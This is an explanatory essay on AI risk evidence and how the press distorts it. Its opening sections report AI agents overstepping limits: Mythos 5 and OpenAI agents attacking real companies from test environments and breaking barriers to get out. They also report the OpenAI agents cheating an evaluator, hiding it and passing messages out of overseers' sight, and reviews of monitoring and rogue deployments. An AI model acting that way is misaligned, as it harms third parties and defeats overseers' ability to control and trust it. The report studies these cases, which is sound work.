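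Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and pursued the task recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company found no sign that Claude coordinated with other agents, hid evidence or had wider goals of its own.

The experiments were less damning for Opus 4.7. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look, and it went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. LeCun's remark that the agents did what people had asked fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, but it fits Mythos 5 badly and the OpenAI agents even worse, because those agents had to break through barriers to get out. The fact that the unreleased model stopped is less encouraging than it first seemed, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

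A separate incident suggests that misconfiguration does not explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The two readings are compatible. A properly sealed test would have prevented all the July intrusions, and so would a model that reliably stayed within its task. Developers can fix a badly sealed test within weeks, but nobody knows how to make a model stay within its task reliably, though there has been some progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per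 cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

Anthropic's first review found this behaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the review counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and in most of them the model probably never came across a real target. The rate among models that did is unknown and must be higher. However, all these models were working on hacking exercises with some safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as bad.

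The United Nations' scientific panel on AI took the more worried view in a brief on 21 September. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the panel treated the OpenAI incident as an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. It noted that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which Anthropic did not find in its own cases. It also warned that today's safeguards may fail once systems can understand and plan around them. One incident can't establish that forecast. But the agents' return within days of the rebuild is a small example of the problem, since OpenAI's engineers had removed the message board without knowing what it was.

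Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which is a reason for caution. METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That leaves out the missed signs in May and the final week. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to investigate its four cases. Some observers also suspected that Anthropic was boasting. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mock version of the announcement: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." This suspicion is a weaker reason for caution, because in the September assessment the company admits that it had misjudged its own product, which would be a strange thing to advertise.

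### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody can directly test whether a model would cause a catastrophe on its own, so companies have to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this risk for the company's own models through a chain of eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious damage unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model before it did catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

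Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

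If the risk is low mainly because current models aren't capable enough, better models could raise it sharply. A model causes a catastrophe by itself only if it is able to, it tries to, and nobody stops it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is capable enough, a 1 in 10 chance that it would try if it were, and a 1 in 2 chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. If a much better model has a 1 in 2 chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 1 in 40, which is 500 times higher. To get back to 1 in 20,000, the developers would have to make the model 500 times less likely to try, make the safeguards 500 times less likely to fail, or combine smaller improvements in both.

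The other two numbers will change too. Newer Claude models behaved better in the simulated incident, which suggests that training can make a model less likely to try. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing the reasoning that developers rely on to see what a model is doing. If better models are also harder to monitor, safeguards will become more likely to fail as they become more important.

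Both camps can cite the review. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor all deny that today's systems are about to cause a catastrophe, and independent evaluators agree. A system with limited abilities can also be safe without having the right goals, as a pocket calculator is. If LeCun is right that language models will never plan well in the real world, their limits could keep people safe for decades.

Christiano, Hubinger and others who fear future systems can point out that METR's review does not give alignment and safeguards as the main reason for the low risk. The review therefore gives little support to the hope that these protections would also work on better models. It also raises doubts about the sceptics' accounts of why people are safe. LeCun trusts in better sandboxes, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control through monitoring and restricted access, but METR was least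 willing to rely on these kinds of protection.

So the disagreement is less about July's models than about how long their limits will last, and the record for hacking suggests that a limit can disappear within a year. To escape human control, a system would need not only to hack but also to keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this risk in agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that those agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's permission, but could not have made them robust. The July incidents fit that finding fairly well, since the OpenAI agents worked without permission for weeks before people shut them down.

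The October review describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. The review covers only one company's models as of July, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since.

METR had much more access for two reports released on 5 November about AI doing AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but they thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's better access also meant that readers can check less. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October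 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors.

A company that relies on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe also has to be able to measure what they can do. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. On 20 November, METR's evaluators reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If this continues, a developer's models could become able to cause a catastrophe some time before the developer realises it.

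## How popular commentary on AI is produced

Few people read a METR review or a company's risk report. Most people learn about AI from news stories, videos and posts, whose writers have to pick a few sentences out of a long and cautious document. This selection often introduces exaggeration, but some of it comes from specialists themselves, who have been making bold claims to reporters since the 1950s.

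### Bold claims before ChatGPT

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The program ran on an IBM computer and learned, after about 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence".

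Rosenblatt later blamed the press. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained about an Oklahoma headline that mentioned a Frankenstein monster. He wrote that his research was mainly about how brains work. But the Times had attributed its forecast to the Navy, which was funding the research, and others to Rosenblatt himself, including the idea of sending perceptrons to explore the planets. The same summer, Rosenblatt announced in his laboratory's magazine the birth of a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", a phrase the Times also printed.

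Other researchers published their forecasts under their own names. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote in an operations research journal that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

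Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He thought researchers kept mistaking an early success for the first step towards intelligence, like someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding for AI shrank sharply afterwards. Lighthill described letters from respected scientists, some of whom thought an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. They wrote to him directly, so the optimism was their own rather than a reporter's.

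Funding for AI returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to configure its customers' orders and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. At a conference panel in 1984, several researchers warned that expectations were too high and that an "AI winter" might follow. It began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and the Pentagon's research agency cut its support. Expert systems did useful work, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover.

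A reporter may have correctly quoted a forecast that looks absurd in an old newspaper. Checking the story against what the specialist said will reveal a misquotation, but it won't show whether the specialist was wrong or was influenced by the need for a grant.

### Who supplies the stories

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the shares may be different now.

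Popular commentary differs from specialists' judgments partly because of how companies release news. A company with a new model writes the announcement and chooses which test results to include. It often briefs a few reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Those reporters have perhaps a day to find an independent opinion, and most independent academics can comment only in general terms because they haven't used the model yet. Other outlets then rewrite the first stories, usually shortening them.

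Universities also sometimes exaggerate research. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news. In 40 per cent of the releases, the university gave readers more direct advice than the researchers had. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. This is a correlation, and the study covered only health research, but it suggests that much of the hype people blame on the media begins in press offices.

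Editors also decide which specialists become famous. For its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, Time had more than 60 reporters and editors choose from a few hundred candidates. They picked 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders, and academics made up 19 per cent of the list. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the interviews Time published with the answers of 330 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The public worried about AI getting out of control and saw only a few benefits, while the "influencers" on Time's list saw many benefits and talked about regulation. Younger influencers, academics and people who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's.

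Moreira and colleagues suggest that influencers talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but interview excerpts can't show that motive. Leaders and the public were also asked different questions. Time's interviewers tailored theirs to each person's achievements, whereas the public answered on a platform that asked directly about fears and hopes. An executive asked about her own product will naturally talk about its benefits, so some of the gap between leaders and the public could come from the way magazines interview leaders.

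### What the coverage contains

The largest recent study of AI risks in the news gives little support to the complaint that journalists are obsessed with extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harms that each article mentioned, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles, from 27 countries. These are the shares of those articles that mentioned each kind of risk:

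| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

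Existential risk came up in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of all those collected. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 per cent).

The figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against their own coding of 1,060 harms and found that it had put 14.6 per cent of them into a plainly wrong category. They left six other kinds of risk out of the results because the model was bad at recognising them. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. Their sample ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

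What people hear about AI depends heavily on where they get their information. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 items about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. News articles were roughly neutral in tone, the least positive of the five channels studied. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and press releases from universities and medical centres were also positive on average. Health journalists, at least, seem to have been more cautious than the institutions they reported on. About 79 per cent of the news articles mentioned a risk to the quality of information, such as invented facts, compared with 57 per cent of the press releases.

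Journalists were much worse at explaining how the technology works. Fewer than 3 per cent of the news articles explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up an answer. On YouTube, where videos are long and many are tutorials, the share was 31 per cent. Three quarters of the news articles covered a particular case or event, and fewer than a third discussed the wider situation. (An article could do both.)

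This preference for events affects which research findings people remember. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, made a better story than the inconclusive follow-up, although the follow-up is the better guide to current tools.

### From Coxon's thread to the headlines

Coxon's original warning, seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, is short enough to follow in detail. In the third post he wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the date. He was describing what other people believe could happen. In the sixth he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

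*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the first post appeared. The timing suggests that this coverage was also arranged in advance, under an embargo like those companies use for product launches. This has no bearing on whether Coxon is right.

Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and was "honestly not sure". Clark outranked Coxon and still had his job, but uncertainty is hard to put in a headline. When Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) covered both posts ten days later, its full headline named only Coxon.

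Editors then attributed one person's words to a group. The next morning, the headline on Chivers's report said "AI researchers" were accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, though the phrase was Coxon's. A week later, Perrigo (2026) wrote about "the industry's growing alarm" in *The AI Tipping Point*. By then the plural was fair, because dozens of people in the industry had publicly backed Coxon, according to a CNN report that Slashdot quotes. CNN also quoted an unnamed researcher who thought a majority of people in this community would see "some chance of it killing everyone", which could mean one in three or one in a million.

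In its opening lines, The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) dropped the word "could" and said Coxon had warned that the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction". It then described the companies as "speedrunning" towards extinction, though Coxon had used "speedrun" to mean that they were trying to solve alignment in a hurry. The article later reprinted much of the thread, including the optimism about coordination, so anyone who read to the end got a fairly accurate account.

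Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within the next decade went through more changes. The headlines compared below come from Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Maxwell, Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) and Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026).

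| Headline | Probability | Time span | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Next 10 years | Anthropic safety researcher |
| Maxwell | 10% | Within 10 years | Anthropic researcher |
| Slashdot | More than 10% | None | Anthropic researcher |
| 650 KENI | None | "Soon" | Anthropic researcher |
| Chen | 10% | By 2030 | Jacob Coxon |

None of the five headlines mentions that Hubinger considered the present risk low, though Maxwell's summary does. Chen's headline is the worst, because it combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date to make a claim that neither of them made. The change of date matters because a 10 per cent chance by 2036 would be only about a 4 per cent chance by the end of 2030 if the risk were spread evenly over the decade. Chen's article attributes both statements correctly just below the headline.

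Tom's Hardware and Slashdot made a subtler change by joining two of Hubinger's phrases. A 10 per cent chance that AI "could" kill everyone literally means a 10 per cent chance that it will be *able* to, which is a weaker claim than his. Most readers probably didn't notice and accepted the number without question. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that journalists and others hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate.

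Translation changed the dates again. On 9 September the Chinese site Huxiu published *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* (尹, 2026), a report under a headline that AI might cause human extinction "within ten years". The text gave the date as the end of the decade, and quoted Coxon telling the Wall Street Journal that many of the most extreme scenarios might be out of control by the end of next year. Nine days later Huxiu published a translation of *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay by a software engineer. The English original quotes Coxon correctly, but the translation changes "end of the decade" to the end of the century, 70 years later.

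Specialists who disagreed mostly appeared in separate articles. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Hinton, Elon Musk, Amodei and Christiano, who all take the danger seriously, and no specialist who thinks it negligible. The Week's only critics are people joking on X. Business Insider's article, a week later, featured mostly sceptical researchers. A reader who saw just one of these stories could easily have concluded that specialists agree. Musk's reported position also differed between articles. Axios lists him as putting the risk as high as 20 per cent, while in Huxiu's translation he dismisses Coxon's warning as a "psy-op".

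Coxon's posts had passed 100 million views within days, and the view count itself became news. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres that spring, and from the public support of colleagues such as Hubinger. He adds that a post can also spread widely for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share it first, and that false claims can spread this way as easily as true ones.

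AI also helped produce some of this coverage. According to a note on Lichtenberg's article, Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research and an editor checked the facts. 650 KENI tagged its story "ai-assisted", but the tag doesn't show whether a person or a program changed Hubinger's timeframe from a decade to "soon".

### An essay that predicted rapid job losses

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, posted the essay *Something Big Is Happening* on X, where it got tens of millions of views. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid shutdowns. He wrote that AI had already taken over the technical part of his job and would soon do the same to other office work.

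Anyone can check the sources for two of his main claims. He wrote that Amodei had predicted AI *will* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The prediction, which appeared in an Axios interview in May 2025, was that AI *could* do so. The Week made the same small change to Coxon's warning.

His other source was METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Shumer reported that the best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. He didn't mention that this figure is for a 50 per cent chance of success, or that the tasks are mostly in software. For an 80 per cent chance, METR's estimate for the same model was 27 minutes.

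Shumer was right about the direction, and his account of programming has held up well. It is too early to judge the prediction for other office jobs, because Amodei's five-year period runs until 2030.

### Debunking a warning

People who write to calm readers down can exaggerate a warning too. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, writes that Coxon "suggests we are on a collision course with human extinction, and soon", and calls this "absolutely preposterous". His summary goes further than the thread, as The Week's opening did. Leaving out the "could" makes the warning both more frightening and easier to dismiss, so it can suit writers who want to alarm people as well as those who want to ridicule the alarm.

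Hamiel overstated the thread, but his account of how worried Coxon is comes closer to what Coxon wrote when he answered questions from the public. Slashdot reports that Coxon said then that mass unemployment would be only "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence". He also said that slowing down could reduce the risk to zero, though only with "radical action".

Other critics focused on Coxon himself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, points out that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. The reported dates conflict, but his time there was certainly short. His "three years" covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His short stay at Anthropic is a good reason to be careful with his account of what people there think, but it matters less because Hubinger has confirmed that part of the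 account.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) accuses Coxon in its headline of failing to answer the most essential question, which is what "we" are supposed to do. His thread does contain proposals, including the pacing agreements, the possible ban, and a call for researchers at the companies to push for different conditions. But only companies, governments and a few thousand researchers could act on these proposals, so the complaint is fair if "we" means Fortune's readers. When members of the public later told Coxon that they felt powerless, he replied that he did too, and advised them to keep their eyes open and press for more transparency.

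## Why specialist and popular views diverge

Newsroom habits explain why headlines drop the "could" from a warning, but not why people who repeat a claim about AI so often sound surer than the people who made it, or why specialists who have seen the same evidence disagree. Sociologists, AI researchers and journalists have offered at least six explanations. Most are easy to believe, and one or two would fit almost any evidence, so it is useful to test each one by what it predicts.

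### Distance and certainty

Since 1972, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has followed the physicists who look for gravitational waves. One of his main conclusions is that "distance lends enchantment", which Collins and Evans (2002) explain in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. At the centre of a scientific dispute is a "core-set" of perhaps a dozen scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on it. They keep hearing one another's objections, so they are slow to become certain. In the short term, the most certain people are scientists just outside the core-set, who know the work only from journals, broadcasts and conversations with colleagues. These sources have to simplify and leave out most of the argument. Outsiders also often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a line of research, and small uncertainties don't help them make it.

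Collins uses "enchantment" to mean that outsiders are too sure that scientific work is right or wrong, not just that they are too enthusiastic about it. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he said that the further you are from the scientific work, "the more decisively perfect—or wrong—it looks".

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a different pattern in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). Uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce the knowledge about it, falls to a low point (the certainty trough) among committed users, and rises again among outsiders and competitors. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that people trust a technology more the better they know it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built them knew how much the accuracy figures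 depended on test flights across the Pacific, whereas in a war the missiles would fly over the Arctic. People who relied on the missiles but hadn't produced the figures tended to accept them, while supporters of a rival weapon, the bomber, doubted the figures.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, found a similar pattern among people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans, a field that had delivered little of what it promised. Those closest to laboratory research expected stem cells to disappoint in the same way, while some potential users of the research thought they would be different.

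Both theories predict that people will state a claim about AI with more certainty as it spreads. The coverage of Coxon's thread fits this prediction well, because several writers who had read only his posts reported what he thought could happen as what he thought would happen. Clark, who was much closer to the research than those writers, wasn't sure what to think, which also fits.

The London survey of 2024 is weaker evidence for "distance lends enchantment" than it appears. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea because the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. But they found a wide variety of worries, and a group can have varied opinions even if every member is certain of his own. One of their comparisons even suggests the opposite. When asked what AI companies should be allowed to train their models on, 25 per cent of the British public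 answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of the researchers. MacKenzie's curve does show uncertainty rising again among outsiders, but he was thinking of people with a reason to distrust the technology. Most people who answer "don't know" have probably just never considered the question.

### The insiders who were most alarmed

In 2026 some of the people closest to the most capable systems, such as Hubinger and Christiano, were also the most frightened. Their fear counts against the version of the distance theory in which alarm comes from people who don't understand the technology.

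One possible reply is that people can be alarmed without being certain. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance is alarmed but also very unsure. Christiano is similarly unsure both whether the danger will arrive and whether anyone could deal with it. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it.

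Collins was writing about certainty long before anyone had to account for Hubinger, so this reply isn't ad hoc. It also predicts that the most categorical verdicts should come from people further from the work, and many do. Hamiel called a warning of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous", and Messer promised a magical age. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose claims go well beyond Christiano's, builds no frontier models.

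LeCun doesn't fit MacKenzie's curve, since he has worked on neural networks for about forty years and has "zero concerns". A defender of MacKenzie could group him with the supporters of the bomber because he is building a rival to language models, and that seems fair. But the curve is then flawed, because it puts an engineer's doubts and a competitor's dismissal at the same height although only the engineer is unsure.

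The reply also leaves a large part of the disagreement unexplained. If distance affects only how certain people are, it can't explain why some people near the models are so much more worried than the typical author of an AI paper.

The trough explains views about controlling AI well but views about its capabilities badly. MacKenzie's engineers doubted that the missiles would perform as promised. One promise about AI is that developers can keep their systems under control, and here the trough predicts roughly what happened in 2026. People who work on alignment doubt the promise, while many of the businesses that buy the models presumably assume that somebody has taken care of it. Another promise is that AI will soon do AI research by itself. The trough predicts that the people building AI would doubt this more, but in the interviews by Field and colleagues the academics had more doubts.

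Brown and Michael offer a possible explanation for the failure on capability. They noticed that scientists who sell their research make very confident claims about it. They suggest that such a scientist has two roles, as a researcher who produces knowledge and as an entrepreneur who uses it to attract investment. The same person can therefore have many doubts in the laboratory but sound certain when talking to investors. On this account, people who build AI would be confident about its capability because they are also selling it.

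Brown and Michael were writing about biotechnology in 2003, so the idea wasn't invented to make the theory fit AI. But it can be made to fit any result, because a confident builder can be said to speak as an entrepreneur and a doubtful one as a researcher. Testing it requires deciding beforehand when each role applies, for instance by comparing what people tell investors with what they tell colleagues. Coxon's account of executives who sound sensible in the press and afraid in private is evidence of this kind, and it fits the idea on the question of control. On capability, the idea predicts that company researchers will be less confident when they are anonymous, but most of those in Field and colleagues' anonymous interviews still expected AI to automate research.

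It is also hard to say who is close to AI. In a 2005 study of climate modellers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the trough on two points. She had trouble telling the producers of models from their users, and she found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' faults. At AI companies the two groups overlap even more, because engineers use the current model to write the code for the next one. They can also miss faults, as when Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave in July.

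There may be no core-set for the question of extinction. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no more authority than the general public outside their own specialism. As Marcus pointed out, extinction depends on much besides machine learning, so Hubinger specializes in only one part of the question, as does everyone who tells him not to worry.

### Caution learned from failure

Academics may be cautious because AI researchers have embarrassed themselves before. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the AI winters gave the field a reputation for overpromising, and that researchers responded by emphasising rigorous results over predictions. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls that this made academics uncomfortable around futurists. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, the first thing the woman next to him said was,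 "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?"

If he is right, academics should be more reluctant than others to predict either doom or paradise. Several of the interviews by Field and colleagues fit this, including the one with the doctoral student who worried about looking like a crackpot. Researchers with the longest careers fit it less well. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest in them, and two of the three are now among the best-known people warning about AI. They may instead have learned from the same history that an approach most experts dismiss can work.

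Conitzer now thinks that AI researchers can misjudge their methods in either direction. Before deep learning, they kept finding that their methods worked less well than they had hoped, especially on large or messy problems. Recently, some methods have worked much better than expected. He writes that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some of them, if asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they go on living as before.

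If such a professor declines to speculate about 2030, a reporter could easily conclude that she doubts much will change, when she may just have been trained not to make forecasts. This would make academics seem more sceptical in the press than they are. A survey comparing researchers who started before 1990 with those who started after 2012 would help show how much of their caution comes from memories of the winters.

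### Which voices carry

In Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, the London team blames the divergence on "a few powerful people" whose loud voices drown out the range of views among researchers. Some of these people lead AI companies, and others are evangelists or "self-proclaimed 'experts'".

Power explains only part of who gets attention. It fits Time's list of influential people, which includes 43 founders and chief executives, but not Coxon, who was 27 and held no leadership position when his thread reached far more people than similar warnings from more senior colleagues. Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the posts by Coxon and Hubinger got huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". Ball thinks the same is true of promises of utopia, and that either will get more clicks than a description of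 AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish.

One explanation is that a claim spreads when it is extreme and the speaker has a suitable job title. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to turn into a headline, which would explain why so few people outside the field have heard of it. This explanation fits social media posts better than newspapers, because the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied mentioned societal and legal harms far more often than existential ones.

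### Money and reputation

Brown and Michael describe how the market rewards promises in biotechnology. An entrepreneur gains as soon as the share price rises. If the promise fails years later, investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses, and the entrepreneur may already have moved on to a newer field. The same reasoning applies outside biology, and it implies that the boldest claims will come from companies that need to raise money, as OpenAI and Anthropic do before their share sales.

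Skeptics can also benefit from their views. LeCun's investors stand to profit if language models stall. Reporters call professors known as critics whenever they need someone to disagree. In some university departments, skepticism is also the safer opinion to hold.

Critics can use incentives to explain any opinion, attributing a boast to the share price, a warning to marketing, and scepticism to a wish for attention. This explanation can be tested only when someone's opinions conflict with their interests, or when one changes without the other. Coxon gave up shares to speak. Conitzer, who has no AI company to promote, finds many of the worried employees "entirely sincere", though he does not base his argument on that impression. Incentives probably affect who speaks in public, and how forcefully, more than they affect what people believe.

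### Models that outsiders can't test

Company staff work with models months before anyone else sees them. If this early access explains their alarm, outsiders should become more alarmed when they get access, and people who have had access should tend to agree.

To find out how much an ordinary user can learn, Conitzer asked a publicly available AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many and made some progress. The resulting model was still not very good, which is unsurprising given how little computing power one customer gets. He learned that AI can carry out most of the steps without help, but he couldn't find out whether a company's best internal model, with far more chips, could build a successor better than itself.

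METR's reports of 5 November come closest to a proper test. Greater access to Anthropic seems to have made the evaluators more impressed by the pace of research without making them expect disaster.

People with access also disagree with each other. Levskaya and Nanda both work for Google, but only Nanda is alarmed. Bengio, who is also alarmed, works at a university. Insiders also don't seem to be hiding much evidence about extinction. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball complains that he could have told that story himself. Unequal access is a good explanation for disagreements about how fast AI research is moving, but not for disagreements about whether humanity will survive.

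### Answers to different questions

Researchers who study language models mostly want to know what the models do now and how they do it, while journalists' readers want to know what will happen to their jobs and their children. If this is the main reason specialist and popular views diverge, much of the divergence should disappear when everyone answers the same question.

Some apparent disagreements about AI arise because people are addressing different questions. The two big surveys of researchers seemed to contradict each other about extinction mainly because they asked different questions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work all day and had objected to his prediction of superintelligence by 2030, writing that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed with much of this. He has argued for a year and a half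 that the models' weakness at learning holds them back at work, and he thinks it is naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all office jobs. But he based his prediction on what AI could do for AI research.

Specialists can talk past each other in the same way. In October, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI improve itself. Some members wanted to fix weaknesses in computer security first, while others wanted a guarantee that the resulting AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

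Conitzer concluded that people in the group were imagining different futures. In one, AI is much stronger than today's but still works mainly through computers. In another, it runs factories and robots but thinks in ways people can follow. In the most extreme future, people can't understand what AI is doing even if it tries to explain, much as a dog couldn't understand you if you asked it whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The whole group was sceptical about going ahead, so a newspaper could fairly have reported that they agreed, even though they would have disagreed about almost every precaution.

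### Patel, Erdil and the same results

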